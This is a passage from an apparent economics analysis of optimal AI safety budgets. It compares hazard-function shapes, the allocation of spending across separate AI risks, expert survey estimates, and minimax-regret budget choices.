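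AI safety has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody observes the risk of catastrophe before and after a safety project, so no trial can check an estimate of risk reduction the way the insulation trial checked McKinsey's estimate. Safeguards can also fail together or depend on one another, so a ranking of safety projects by cost per unit of risk reduction could change whenever one of them is completed.

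Computing power is the closest thing to a measurable quantity linking safety spending to catastrophe risk, since a regulator can count chips. But unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect whoever emits it, a given amount of computing poses a danger that depends on what the developer trains and how. A model that used computing power in place of tons would still need a hazard function to relate it to catastrophe risk. AI modellers, like climate modellers, would have to base that function on theory and expert judgment, because they have no record of past catastrophes.

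### Would halting AI development be a backstop?

In the AI case, both the infinite first return and the finite price of complete safety need a justification. A halt is the obvious candidate for justifying the finite price. If society can always stop developing more dangerous systems, it should never pay more for safety than a halt would cost.

That cost is mostly forgone growth, and whether it is finite depends on γ. Suppose that consumption grows at g₀ = 2 percent a year without further AI development and at a faster rate g₁ with it, and that the discount rate ρ is also 2 percent. A permanent halt then costs (g₁ − g₀)/ρ² years of today's consumption if γ is 1, and 1/(ρ + g₀) − 1/(ρ + g₁) years if γ is 2.

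The table also gives the break-even risk, the chance of immediate catastrophe at which a halt that removed all the risk would be as good as going ahead. The calculation uses Jones's figure of 180 years of consumption for the value of survival without AI.

| Growth with AI, per year | Cost of a halt, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Cost of a halt, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
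| 3% | 25 years | 12% | 5 years | 3% |
| 10% | 200 years | 53% | 17 years | 8% |
| 30% | 700 years | 80% | 22 years | 11% |
| Unlimited | infinite | 100% | 25 years | 12% |

If γ is 2, the cost of a halt never exceeds 25 years of consumption, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Any risk above about 12 percent would then justify a permanent halt, whatever growth AI could bring. If γ is 1, the cost is finite for any particular growth rate but has no upper limit, so a halt caps the price of safety only if we know how fast the economy would grow with AI. The calculation leaves out any reduction in mortality from AI, which would make a halt more costly, and γ does not limit that part of the cost in the same way.

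Tsur and Zemel's argument applies only in part. In their model, the extra cost of clean energy stays fixed as the economy grows, whereas a richer society gives up more dollars when it forgoes growth. With γ at 2, the utility lost by forgoing growth still shrinks as society gets richer. If consumption doubles before society makes the choice, the break-even risk for 30 percent growth falls from 11 to 5 percent, so a growing society becomes steadily more willing to stop. With γ at 1, the same doubling lowers the break-even risk only from 80 to 77 percent.

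A halt may also fail to remove all the risk. It prevents the step hazard of new advances but not the state hazard of existing systems, and other developers may continue in secret or in countries that have not agreed to stop. If a halt removed only half the risk, the break-even risk for 30 percent growth and γ at 2 would rise from 11 to about 20 percent. Enforcement also has a cost, which could rise as computing gets cheaper and more groups become able to train dangerous systems, whereas DICE's backstop gets cheaper every year.

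Nordhaus's original definition also required the backstop to meet the same demand as the fuel it replaced. A halt does not, because people go without the benefits of more advanced AI. A closer equivalent would be a way of building AI that developers knew to be safe and that could do the same work at a higher cost. The extra cost per unit of work would then cap the price of safety, as the price of clean energy does in Tsur and Zemel's model. Nobody can yet put a figure on that cost, because no developer has shown that such a method exists for the most capable systems.

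## Dividing a budget among separate AI risks

An AI catastrophe could happen in several ways. Developers could lose control of a powerful system, terrorists could use AI to design a pandemic, or an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down power grids for months. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an engineered pandemic less likely but does little to prevent a loss of control. Each risk therefore has its own curve relating spending to the chance of catastrophe, and a society has to decide how to divide its safety budget as well as how large to make it.

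### The same return on every last dollar

Let sᵢ be spending on channel i and δᵢ(sᵢ) the risk that remains there. When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum. (Cumulative hazards add exactly, whatever their size.) Suppose that the last dollar spent on pandemics removes twice as much risk as the last dollar spent on cyberattacks. Moving a dollar from cyberattacks to pandemics then lowers the total risk at no cost, and further moves keep helping until the two returns are equal. At the best division, every channel that gets money satisfies

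−δᵢ′(sᵢ) = λ

where λ is the common marginal return. A channel gets nothing if even its first dollar would return less than λ. If society also chooses the size of the budget, λV equals u′(c), which is the first-order condition for a single risk again.

The rule assumes that all the catastrophes are equally bad. If one would destroy half as much value as the others, its marginal return counts half as much.

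When two AI risks each fall exponentially with the money spent on them, the first dollar can achieve a larger reduction in the smaller risk. Suppose one risk starts at 1 percent and has a decay rate of 10 per unit of GDP share, so each extra 1 percent of GDP spent on it removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. The other starts at 0.5 percent and has a decay rate of 40, so each extra 1 percent of GDP removes about a third. The return on the first dollar is the decay rate times the starting risk, which is 0.1 for the larger risk and 0.2 for the smaller one.

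The smaller risk therefore gets all the money until its return has halved, which happens when spending reaches ln(2)/40, or 1.7 percent of GDP. After that, four-fifths of each additional dollar goes to the larger risk, because its return falls only a quarter as fast. If the total budget S is above 1.7 percent of GDP, the smaller risk gets (ln 2 + 10S)/50.

| Total budget, percent of GDP | Spent on the larger risk | Spent on the smaller risk | Larger risk left, percent | Smaller risk left, percent | Total left, percent |
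|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Dividing the budget poorly matters most when the budget is small. With 2 percent of GDP, the best division removes 0.28 percentage points of risk, while spending everything on the larger risk removes only 0.18. With 10 percent of GDP, even an equal split leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent, barely more than the best division leaves.

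### Why the total is not exponential

Both channels in the example are exponential, but their total is not. The first dollars reduce the total at a rate of 0.2/0.015, or 13.3 per unit of GDP share. That rate falls as the smaller risk shrinks, because the untouched larger risk makes up more and more of what remains. Once both channels get money, the total is

1.25% × e^(−8(S − 0.0173))

The decay rate of 8 is lower than either channel's own rate because cutting the total by some fraction now means cutting both risks by that fraction and paying for both. The costs add, so 1/8 = 1/10 + 1/40.

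A planner who saw only the effect of the first dollars might fit a single exponential with a decay rate of 13.3. If survival is worth 122 years of consumption and all the spending falls in one year, as in the logistic example, this planner would spend 20.5 percent of GDP and expect a remaining risk of 0.10 percent. The actual risk would be 0.28 percent. The best budget is 25.6 percent of GDP, which leaves a risk of 0.19 percent.

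The error grows when the channels differ more. Suppose four channels each carry a risk of 0.25 percent, with decay rates of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The easiest channel gets all of the first 0.23 percent of GDP. The second starts to get money at that point, the third at 2.8 percent and the hardest at 28 percent. The total risk at those three budgets is 0.78, 0.53 and 0.28 percent, so each roughly tenfold increase in the budget removes about a quarter of a percentage point. A single exponential fitted to the effect of the first dollars would predict a risk of 0.001 percent at a budget of 2.8 percent, about one five-hundredth of the true figure.

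Other mixtures of exponentials resemble other curves. If each harder channel carried half as much risk as the one before it, a tenfold increase in spending would roughly halve total risk, which is a power law with k of about 0.3. A channel that no spending can reduce puts a permanent floor under total risk. Jones's curve, an exponential with a floor, also describes two channels of equal size, only one of which responds to spending.

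So a smooth curve for "AI risk" may mostly reflect the order in which society deals with easy and hard problems, and need not describe any single technology of safety. The curve holds only if society deals with the problems in that order.

### Power laws and S-shaped curves

On a power law, the marginal return is kᵢδᵢ/sᵢ. Setting this equal to λ for every channel gives

sᵢ = kᵢδᵢ/λ

Under the best division, each channel gets money in proportion to its elasticity times its remaining risk. Every channel gets some money, because the first dollar spent on any channel has an infinite return. Suppose that, at the best division, the risk of losing control is 1 percent with an elasticity of 0.1, and the risk of an engineered pandemic is 0.5 percent with an elasticity of 0.4. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the pandemic risk gets two-thirds of the money even though it is half as large as the risk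 of losing control.

The remaining risk in this formula falls as spending rises, which narrows the differences between the channels' budgets. If two channels both have an elasticity of 0.5, and one is ten times as dangerous as the other at equal spending, the more dangerous one should get 4.6 times as much money.

The elasticity of total risk is the average of the channels' elasticities, weighted by each channel's remaining risk. In the example it is 0.2. As the budget grows, the pandemic risk falls faster and its weight shrinks, so the total elasticity falls toward 0.1. An elasticity measured at today's budget is therefore likely to be too high for a much larger budget.

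With S-shaped returns, the division that equalizes marginal returns can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose two identical channels each carry a risk of 1 percent and follow the earlier logistic curve, which is steepest at 10 percent of GDP. Splitting a budget of 10 percent of GDP equally makes the marginal returns match but removes only 0.14 percentage points of risk, while spending it all on one channel removes 0.50 points. For these two channels, concentrating the money is better for any budget below 20 percent of GDP, and an equal split is better above that. A society whose budget grew slowly past 20 percent would have to move half its money to the other channel all at once.

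### Safeguards in series

Channels add because any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. Safeguards against a single danger multiply, because the danger has to get past all of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If c, g and e are the chances that a danger gets past each layer, given that it has passed the earlier ones, the probability of extinction is

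p = c × g × e

Halving c, g or e also halves p, so they advise asking which layer a budget can halve the most times. Comparing cuts in percentage points can mislead. If c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 10 percent, p is 1 percent. Cutting c by five percentage points lowers p to 0.75 percent, while cutting e by five points lowers it to 0.5 percent.

They conclude that a large enough budget should go to all three layers, because returns within each layer diminish. This requires more than ordinary diminishing returns. Each extra dollar must remove a smaller *fraction* of a layer's failure probability than the dollar before it, as happens when that probability follows a power law or approaches a floor. If each layer's failure probability instead falls along a plain exponential, the exponents add up, and the whole budget, whatever its size, should go to the layer with the highest decay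 rate.

When each layer's failure probability follows a power law in spending, the best division of the budget among layers depends on their elasticities and not on how likely each layer is to fail. Layers with elasticities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get one-sixth, one-third and one-half of the money. The elasticities add up, so doubling the budget cuts p by 34 percent. If the same three elasticities belonged to separate channels with equal remaining risks, doubling the budget would cut total risk by only about 13 percent.

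Some layers are nearly useless against some dangers. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' asteroid example, a large impact would almost certainly become a global catastrophe, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food rather than to the response layer. For AI, the weak layer may be resilience. Isolated shelters could protect some people from a pandemic that travels with its carriers, but they would offer less protection from an AI system trying to kill everyone, because it could anticipate the survivors' plans.

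Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave how to divide money between different dangers to later work, and suggest that researchers assume a specific curve for each layer. If the curves are power laws, layer j of danger i should get money in proportion to kᵢⱼpᵢ, where kᵢⱼ is the layer's elasticity and pᵢ is the total remaining probability of that danger.

Some safeguards, as better international cooperation might, protect against several channels at once. In the two-channel example with a 10 percent budget, removing a tenth of both risks through separate spending would cost about 1.3 percent of GDP, so a single measure that achieved the same reduction would be worth that much.

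The formula for p holds even if the layers tend to fail together, because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. But the rules for dividing money among layers assume that strengthening one layer doesn't change the chances of getting past the others.

### When one risk changes the value of reducing another

The equal-return rule treats the benefit of reducing one risk as independent of the other risks. This is only approximately true, because people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. If the chance of surviving everything else is P, removing a small risk q raises the overall chance of survival by qP.

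Economists have studied this problem in medicine. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a health programme only by its target disease can greatly understate its effect, because people who expect to survive one disease have more reason to protect themselves against others. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), finds evidence of this in the United Nations' immunisation programme, among causes of death linked by behaviour but not by biology. *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (2002) looks for the conditions under which such investments reinforce each other and finds that, without them, some can become substitutes.

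The equal-return rule does not generally imply the 1997 version's further prediction that people will equalise their risk of dying from different causes. In the two-channel example, the larger risk has a quarter of the smaller one's decay rate, so it stays four times as large once both get money. The remaining risks would be equal only if the decay rates were equal.

For one-time risks of about 1 percent, cutting one from 1 to 0.5 percent raises the value of reducing another by only half a percent. Spending 1 percent of consumption on the first risk has a larger effect in the opposite direction, because with γ at 2 the utility lost by spending the next dollar rises about 2 percent. Jones therefore suggests putting other existential risks into the discount factor, where small ones would hardly affect the results.

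The interaction is large when risk is high. Gan's front-loaded policy lowers the risk of losing control from 75 to 51 percent, which nearly doubles the chance of surviving to benefit from protection against other risks.

Recurring hazards interact more strongly too. If each year of civilisation is equally good, a small permanent reduction in hazard is worth 1/(ρ + δ)² per unit removed, where δ is now the total hazard rate. For a channel with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent, raising the hazard from all other causes from 0.1 to 1 percent a year cuts the value of reducing this one by about half. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the same change cuts the value to a sixteenth.

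### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

Catastrophes that people survive interact in the opposite way. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models events that each destroy part of consumption. When γ is above 1, the risk of a second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because a further loss hurts people more if they are already poor.

In their simplest example, γ is 2 and two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption to avert one of them, and 60 percent to avert both. Suppose that averting each costs 35 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but society should carry out only one, because after averting one catastrophe, people would give up only 33 percent to avert the other.

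In the general model, wᵢ is the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert catastrophe i, and τᵢ is the share that averting it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − γ) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − γ) − 1

The benefits Bᵢ then add, while the costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / (product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

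If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. This threshold rises with B₁, so the second project is harder to justify when the first is more valuable.

Choosing projects one at a time, starting with the best, can therefore miss the best combination. In another of their examples, one project has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The formula gives 1.33 for the first project alone, 1.37 for all three, and 1.41 for the two smaller projects alone. A planner who started with the best single project and only added others would never reach that pair, because it leaves out the first project.

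Much of this strangeness comes from large, all-or-nothing projects. When society can choose how far to reduce each danger, and reducing a danger is cheap at first but prohibitively expensive near full elimination, Martin and Pindyck find that the ratio of benefit to marginal cost should be the same for every danger. This is the equal-return rule, except that the required ratio is above 1 and rises as society averts more of the other dangers. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the interaction disappears and society can judge each project separately.

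They also apply the formula to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, each of which passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With γ at 2, society should avert a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They describe many of the inputs as speculative.

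Which kind of interaction applies to AI depends on how it causes harm. Lowering the chance of extinction from a loss of control makes preventing other disasters more worthwhile, because more people will be alive to suffer them. Preventing a cyberattack that would wreck the economy makes preventing another economic disaster somewhat less urgent. Treating both as a single "AI risk" hides this difference.

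### What experts believe about separate risks

To use any of these rules, a planner needs to know how each channel responds to spending. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of separate AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

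The study covers 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for a world without additional AI-specific safeguards and once for a world where governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

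With mitigation, average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale (median 0.44). The probability of the catastrophic level (for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses) varied more.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
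| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The two risk estimates in each row have no spending levels attached, so they can't be placed as points on a hazard function. The researchers deliberately left the mitigation scenario vague because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. Different experts may therefore have imagined very different programmes. An exponential fitted to the table gives misalignment a slightly higher decay rate than weapons if experts pictured equal spending on both, but only about a ninth of the weapons rate if they pictured ten times as much spending on misalignment. The best division of a budget would be very different in the two cases.

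Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, and they note that the larger falls may just reflect higher starting points. Average severity is even harder to use than the probabilities, because a one-point step on the scale can range from a few more casualties to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

The categories also overlap, so adding the rows would count some catastrophes twice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction. Forecasters in tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

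The experts' ratings of which dangers are largest are a poor guide to dividing money. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. In the two-channel example, a proportional division happens to be almost exactly right for a budget of 10 percent of GDP, but for a budget of 2 percent it removes 13 percent less risk than the best division. If the larger risk did not respond to spending, a proportional division would waste two-thirds of the money.

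Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. If the study asked experts to estimate the risk remaining in each channel at two or three stated budgets, their answers would give at least a few points on the curve relating that channel's risk to spending.

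## Five curves fitted to the same evidence

Each published model uses its own curve and its own figures for risk, spending and the value of survival, so the resulting budgets differ for several reasons. To isolate the effect of the curve, one can fit every curve to the same evidence, keep everything else fixed, and solve for the budget under each one.

Suppose a society spends 1 percent of a year's GDP on safety and faces a one-time risk of 1 percent at that budget. Suppose also that the elasticity of risk with respect to spending is 0.05 at that budget, so raising the budget by 1 percent would lower the risk to 0.9995 percent. As in Jones, utility is −1/c plus a constant (γ = 2), and survival is worth about 122 years of consumption. All the spending falls in a single year, as in the logistic example, so that costs and benefits are in the same units.

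The evidence gives the height and slope of the curve at one point, which is enough to determine both parameters of a power law or a plain exponential. The other three curves each have a third parameter that has to be assumed: an exponent of 2.6 for the climate-type curve (the value in DICE), a steepness b of 50 for the logistic, and a floor of 0.5 percent, half the present risk, for the exponential with a floor.

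| Curve | Risk in percent at spending s | Best budget, percent of a year's GDP | Risk left, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | (s/0.01)^(−0.05) | 5.1 | 0.92 |
| Climate-type | 1.13 × (1 − (s/2.77)^(1/2.6)) | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Logistic | 1.11 / (1 + e^(50(s − 0.0539))) | 13.2 | 0.02 |
| Exponential with floor | 0.5 + 0.5e^(−10(s − 0.01)) | 15.7 | 0.62 |
| Exponential | e^(−5(s − 0.01)) | 25.4 | 0.29 |

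The power law is the easiest to solve by hand. With this utility function, the rule for the best budget becomes

s/(1 − s)² = 122 × η × δ(s)

Under the power law, η is 0.05 at every budget, so the right side is 6.1δ(s). At a budget of 5 percent, the left side is 0.0554 and the right side is 0.0563, so spending slightly more would still be worthwhile. At 5.2 percent, they are 0.0579 and 0.0562, so the budget is too large. The two sides are equal at 5.07 percent, where the risk is 0.92 percent.

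On the other curves the elasticity changes with spending, so it is simpler to return to the first-order condition, 1/(1 − s)² = −122δ′(s). For the plain exponential the right side is 6.1e^(−5(s − 0.01)), and both sides equal 1.80 at a budget of 25.4 percent.

### Why the budgets differ fivefold

At 1 percent of GDP, the next dollar buys about six dollars' worth of survival on all five curves, so the best budget is above 1 percent on each. The curves differ in how quickly that return falls. By 10 percent of GDP, the marginal return has fallen to 9 percent of its starting value on the power law, but only to 64 percent on the plain exponential. On the logistic, it rises until spending reaches 5.4 percent of GDP, then falls sharply.

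The curve with the largest optimal budget does not leave the least risk. The optimal budget under the plain exponential is nearly twice that under the logistic, yet the remaining risk is 13 times as high. The climate-type curve has almost the same optimal budget as the logistic but leaves about 36 times as much risk. A budget can therefore be roughly right even if the forecast of the remaining risk is badly wrong.

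The evidence also allows a wider than fivefold range of best budgets, because the third parameters are guesses. If the floor is 0.9 percent instead of 0.5, the same height and slope give a best budget of 4.4 percent, lower than on the power law. With no floor, the best budget is 25.4 percent. Reducing the steepness of the logistic from 50 to 20 raises its best budget to 21 percent, and increasing it to 100 lowers the budget to 8.6 percent.

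### When the case for more spending is weaker

The next table shows the optimal budget for each curve when the value of survival or the elasticity changes. When the elasticity changes, the curves are refitted so that a budget of 1 percent still gives a risk of 1 percent.

| Curve | Baseline | Survival worth 61 years | Survival worth 12.2 years | Elasticity 0.01 | Elasticity 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
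| Power law | 5.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Climate-type | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Logistic | 13.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Exponential with floor | 15.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Exponential | 25.4 | 16.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |

Halving the value of survival lowers every budget and slightly widens the range, making the largest budget six times the smallest. An elasticity of 0.01 makes the largest budget almost 14 times the smallest.

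On all four curves with diminishing returns, the best budget is above 1 percent only if the value of survival, in years of consumption, multiplied by the elasticity exceeds 1.02. Survival must therefore be worth at least 20.4 years when the elasticity is 0.05. If survival is worth 122 years, the elasticity must be at least 0.0084. Below these limits, the best budget is under 1 percent on all four curves, and it soon reaches zero on the two exponentials.

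The logistic is the exception, because the next dollar can bring a poor return just before the curve gets steep. With an elasticity of 0.05, the logistic's best budget stays well above 1 percent until survival is worth less than about 10.8 years. A lower elasticity raises that budget, because the steep part of the refitted curve is further away. So whether to spend more depends on the choice of curve when survival is worth between 10.8 and 20.4 years, or when the elasticity is below 0.0084.

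This disagreement matters in practice because of how long the spending lasts. If society has to spend 1 percent of GDP in each of ten years to bring a one-time risk down to 1 percent, the same benefit costs ten times as much as it would with a single year of spending. This is equivalent to valuing survival at 12.2 years (the third column of figures in the table). Spending should then be cut under four of the curves, but set at 7.9 percent of GDP a year under the logistic.

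### Slopes in the published calibrations

So far all five curves have had the same slope at the starting point, but the slopes in two published models differ by a factor of 25. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main hazard function, with β at its calibrated value of about 87, giving up 0.1 percent of consumption removes 8.3 percent of the risk. Jones's α is about 7, about a twelfth of β, and it applies only to the half of the risk that spending can remove, so the same sacrifice removes only 0.35 percent of the total risk. The two slopes are directly comparable because both models measure spending as a share of a decade's output.

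At small budgets, fitting the five curves to the same evidence affects their predictions more than their different shapes do. In the matched example, doubling spending from 1 to 2 percent of GDP is predicted to reduce the risk by 3.4 to 6.1 percent, depending on the curve, a difference of less than a factor of two.

The slope can also determine whether any spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 1 percent and we count the cost of all ten years, the best budget on Jones's curve with his slope is zero, as in the corrected version of his model. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slope, the best budget is about 2.7 percent of GDP a year on an exponential curve, and about 0.6 percent on a power law with the same risk and elasticity at $400 billion of spending.

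Yet the two judgments behind these slopes may not conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on Shulman and Thornley's estimate that spending 0.064 percent of a decade's consumption would remove at least 5.4 percent of the risk. Jones guesses that spending a year of GDP, a tenth of the decade's total, would remove 25 percent. Each model fits a curve to its one estimate and extends that curve to budgets about 150 times larger or smaller.

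Suppose that both judgments describe the same risk, and treat them as two observations on one curve. No plain exponential or logistic curve that starts at the full risk can pass through both, because the first point would imply that nearly all the risk had gone by the second. Three other curves can:

- A shifted power law with an exponent of about 0.05 gives a best budget of 0.5 percent of GDP a year.
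- An exponential on which only a quarter of the risk is removable gives 0.6 percent.
- A climate-type curve with an exponent of 3.3 gives 0.3 percent.

Although the formulas have little in common, these budgets are within a factor of two of one another because the best budget now lies between two fitted points. The figures deserve little trust, since both judgments behind them are guesses, one about AI and the other about existential risks in general. But a second guess about the risk at a very different budget narrows the range far more than a more precise guess about the risk at the first budget would.

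### What evidence could separate the curves

The next table shows the risk that each matched curve predicts at budgets other than 1 percent of GDP.

| Curve | Risk at 0.1% of GDP | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.12% | 0.97% | 0.92% | 0.89% |
| Climate-type | 1.08% | 0.96% | 0.89% | 0.81% |
| Logistic | 1.04% | 0.94% | 0.61% | 0.10% |
| Exponential with floor | 1.05% | 0.95% | 0.84% | 0.70% |
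| Exponential | 1.05% | 0.95% | 0.82% | 0.64% |

Measuring the risk at a safety budget of 2 percent of GDP would be almost useless for choosing between the curves, because their predictions differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. Telling the two exponentials apart would require measuring the risk to about a thousandth of a percentage point. At 10 percent of GDP, the predictions range from 0.10 to 0.89 percent, so even a rough estimate could rule out some of the curves. A survey asking experts for the remaining risk at several budgets should therefore space those budgets by factors of ten rather than ask about modest increases.

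The United States now spends well under 0.01 percent of GDP on AI safety. At 0.01 percent of GDP, the risk is about 1.26 percent on the matched power law and about 1.05 percent on either exponential. Observing how risk changes as spending rises from today's level to 1 percent of GDP could therefore show whether the first dollars are unusually productive, but it would reveal almost nothing about a floor on risk.

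Comparing the elasticity at two budgets can help identify a threshold. When spending doubles from 1 to 2 percent of GDP, the elasticity more than triples on the matched logistic, from 0.05 to 0.155, but only doubles on the plain exponential. An elasticity that grows faster than spending suggests that safety measures depend on one another or that the steep part of the curve lies at higher spending. Project-level evidence could suggest the same, for instance if half-finished safety programmes reliably achieve nothing.

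A floor is harder to detect from the total risk. On the matched curve with a floor, the elasticity keeps rising until spending reaches about 13 percent of GDP, so the curve shows no obvious flattening at any smaller budget. Engineering evidence seems more promising. If investigators found even one cause of catastrophe that defeats every known safeguard and that no spending makes less likely, they would have evidence of a floor without estimating the whole curve.

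The evidence needed to test Gan's model is hard to collect. Gan's list includes the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed hazard, and he points out that counting publications or evaluation tasks would not measure that rate. Any estimate of the hazard would still be an assessor's judgment. Spending is also poorly measured. The AI company Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

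The curve may also shift while researchers measure it. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that working with current models has made safety research much more productive over the past few years. If so, budgets observed in different years lie on different curves. More capable models also raise the underlying danger, which could entirely hide the effect of higher spending.

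### Choosing a budget without knowing the curve

A planner who cannot tell the curves apart still has to pick a number. One approach is to give each curve a probability and minimise the expected loss, which for a one-time risk amounts to using the average of the curves. With equal weights on the five matched curves, the first-order condition is

1/(1 − s)² = −122 × (the average of the five slopes)

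and the best budget is 14.6 percent of a year's GDP. The result is not very sensitive to the weights. Giving the power law a weight of one-half and dividing the rest equally lowers the budget only to 12.4 percent.

Minimax regret is another way to choose a budget, and it doesn't require assigning probabilities to the curves. A budget's regret is the loss from choosing it instead of the best budget for the true curve. The minimax regret budget is the one whose largest regret across the curves is smallest. The table gives regret in days of consumption per person.

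| Budget, percent of GDP | Power law | Climate-type | Logistic | Exponential with floor | Exponential | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 | 47 | 384 | 107 | 193 | 384 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 12 | 222 | 49 | 127 | 222 |
| 14.6 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 15.7 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 25.4 | 73 | 24 | 59 | 25 | 0 | 73 |

The minimax-regret budget is 15.7 percent. It balances the regret from overspending if the power law is true against the regret from underspending if the plain exponential is true. By coincidence, it is also the best budget for the exponential with a floor.

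With either method, we would lose at most about a month's consumption from not knowing the curve, while staying at 1 percent could lose us more than a year's. In this example, the choice is therefore fairly clear even though estimates of the best budget differ by a factor of five.

The choice is much less clear if the spending has to continue for ten years. The equal-weight budget falls to about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, because the other four curves outweigh the logistic. Overspending becomes the larger danger, since spending the 7.9 percent a year that the logistic implies would lose 235 days of consumption in total if the power law were true, while staying at 1 percent would lose 59 days if the logistic were true.

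Minimax regret also depends on which curves the planner includes, especially at the extremes. In the one-year example, adding the exponential with a floor of 0.9 percent lowers the minimax-regret budget to 14.1 percent and raises the largest regret to 35 days. It also lowers the equal-weight budget to 13.3 percent.

Climate economists have faced the same problem. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) reviews work by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio that applied minimax regret to six prominent climate models. It objects that there is no reason to think any of the six is correct, and proposes giving each model a degree of membership in the set of possibilities without assuming that one of them must be true. The same objection applies to five convenient curves for AI risk, so a regret of 26 days is the worst case only among those five.

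The value of survival can also be uncertain. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treats both the climate model and the discount rate as uncertain, the latter partly because people disagree about how to weigh future generations. Its results point to a relatively low discount rate of 2 percent.

### Published tests of the curve's shape

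The most thorough test of this kind comes from climate economics. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models by combining published versions of four components: economic and population growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. The damage functions differ in form as well as size. Some reduce output only in the year of the warming, while others slow economic growth, so the losses persist. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested each path in all 100 models.

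The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80 percent of the paths take longer, and 30 percent don't reach net zero until after 2100. A policy that maximises expected welfare with equal weight on every model reaches it nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path.

The gap arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the worst cases involve damage functions in which warming slows growth. The form of the damage function therefore strongly affects the recommended policy, as the form of the hazard function does in the matched example.

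Puzzlingly, their path chosen to minimise average regret also reaches zero in 2050. If regret is measured in the same units as welfare, minimising its average over equally weighted models should favour the same policy as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each model is fixed. In the matched example, both criteria give 14.6 percent. Part of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from how Rennels and colleagues convert welfare into regret, and not only from a greater aversion to bad outcomes.

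Tests in AI-risk models are narrower. Jones's ten million simulations vary the parameters of a single curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try two other hazard functions to study the long-run path of the hazard, but they do not refit them to compare today's optimal budgets.

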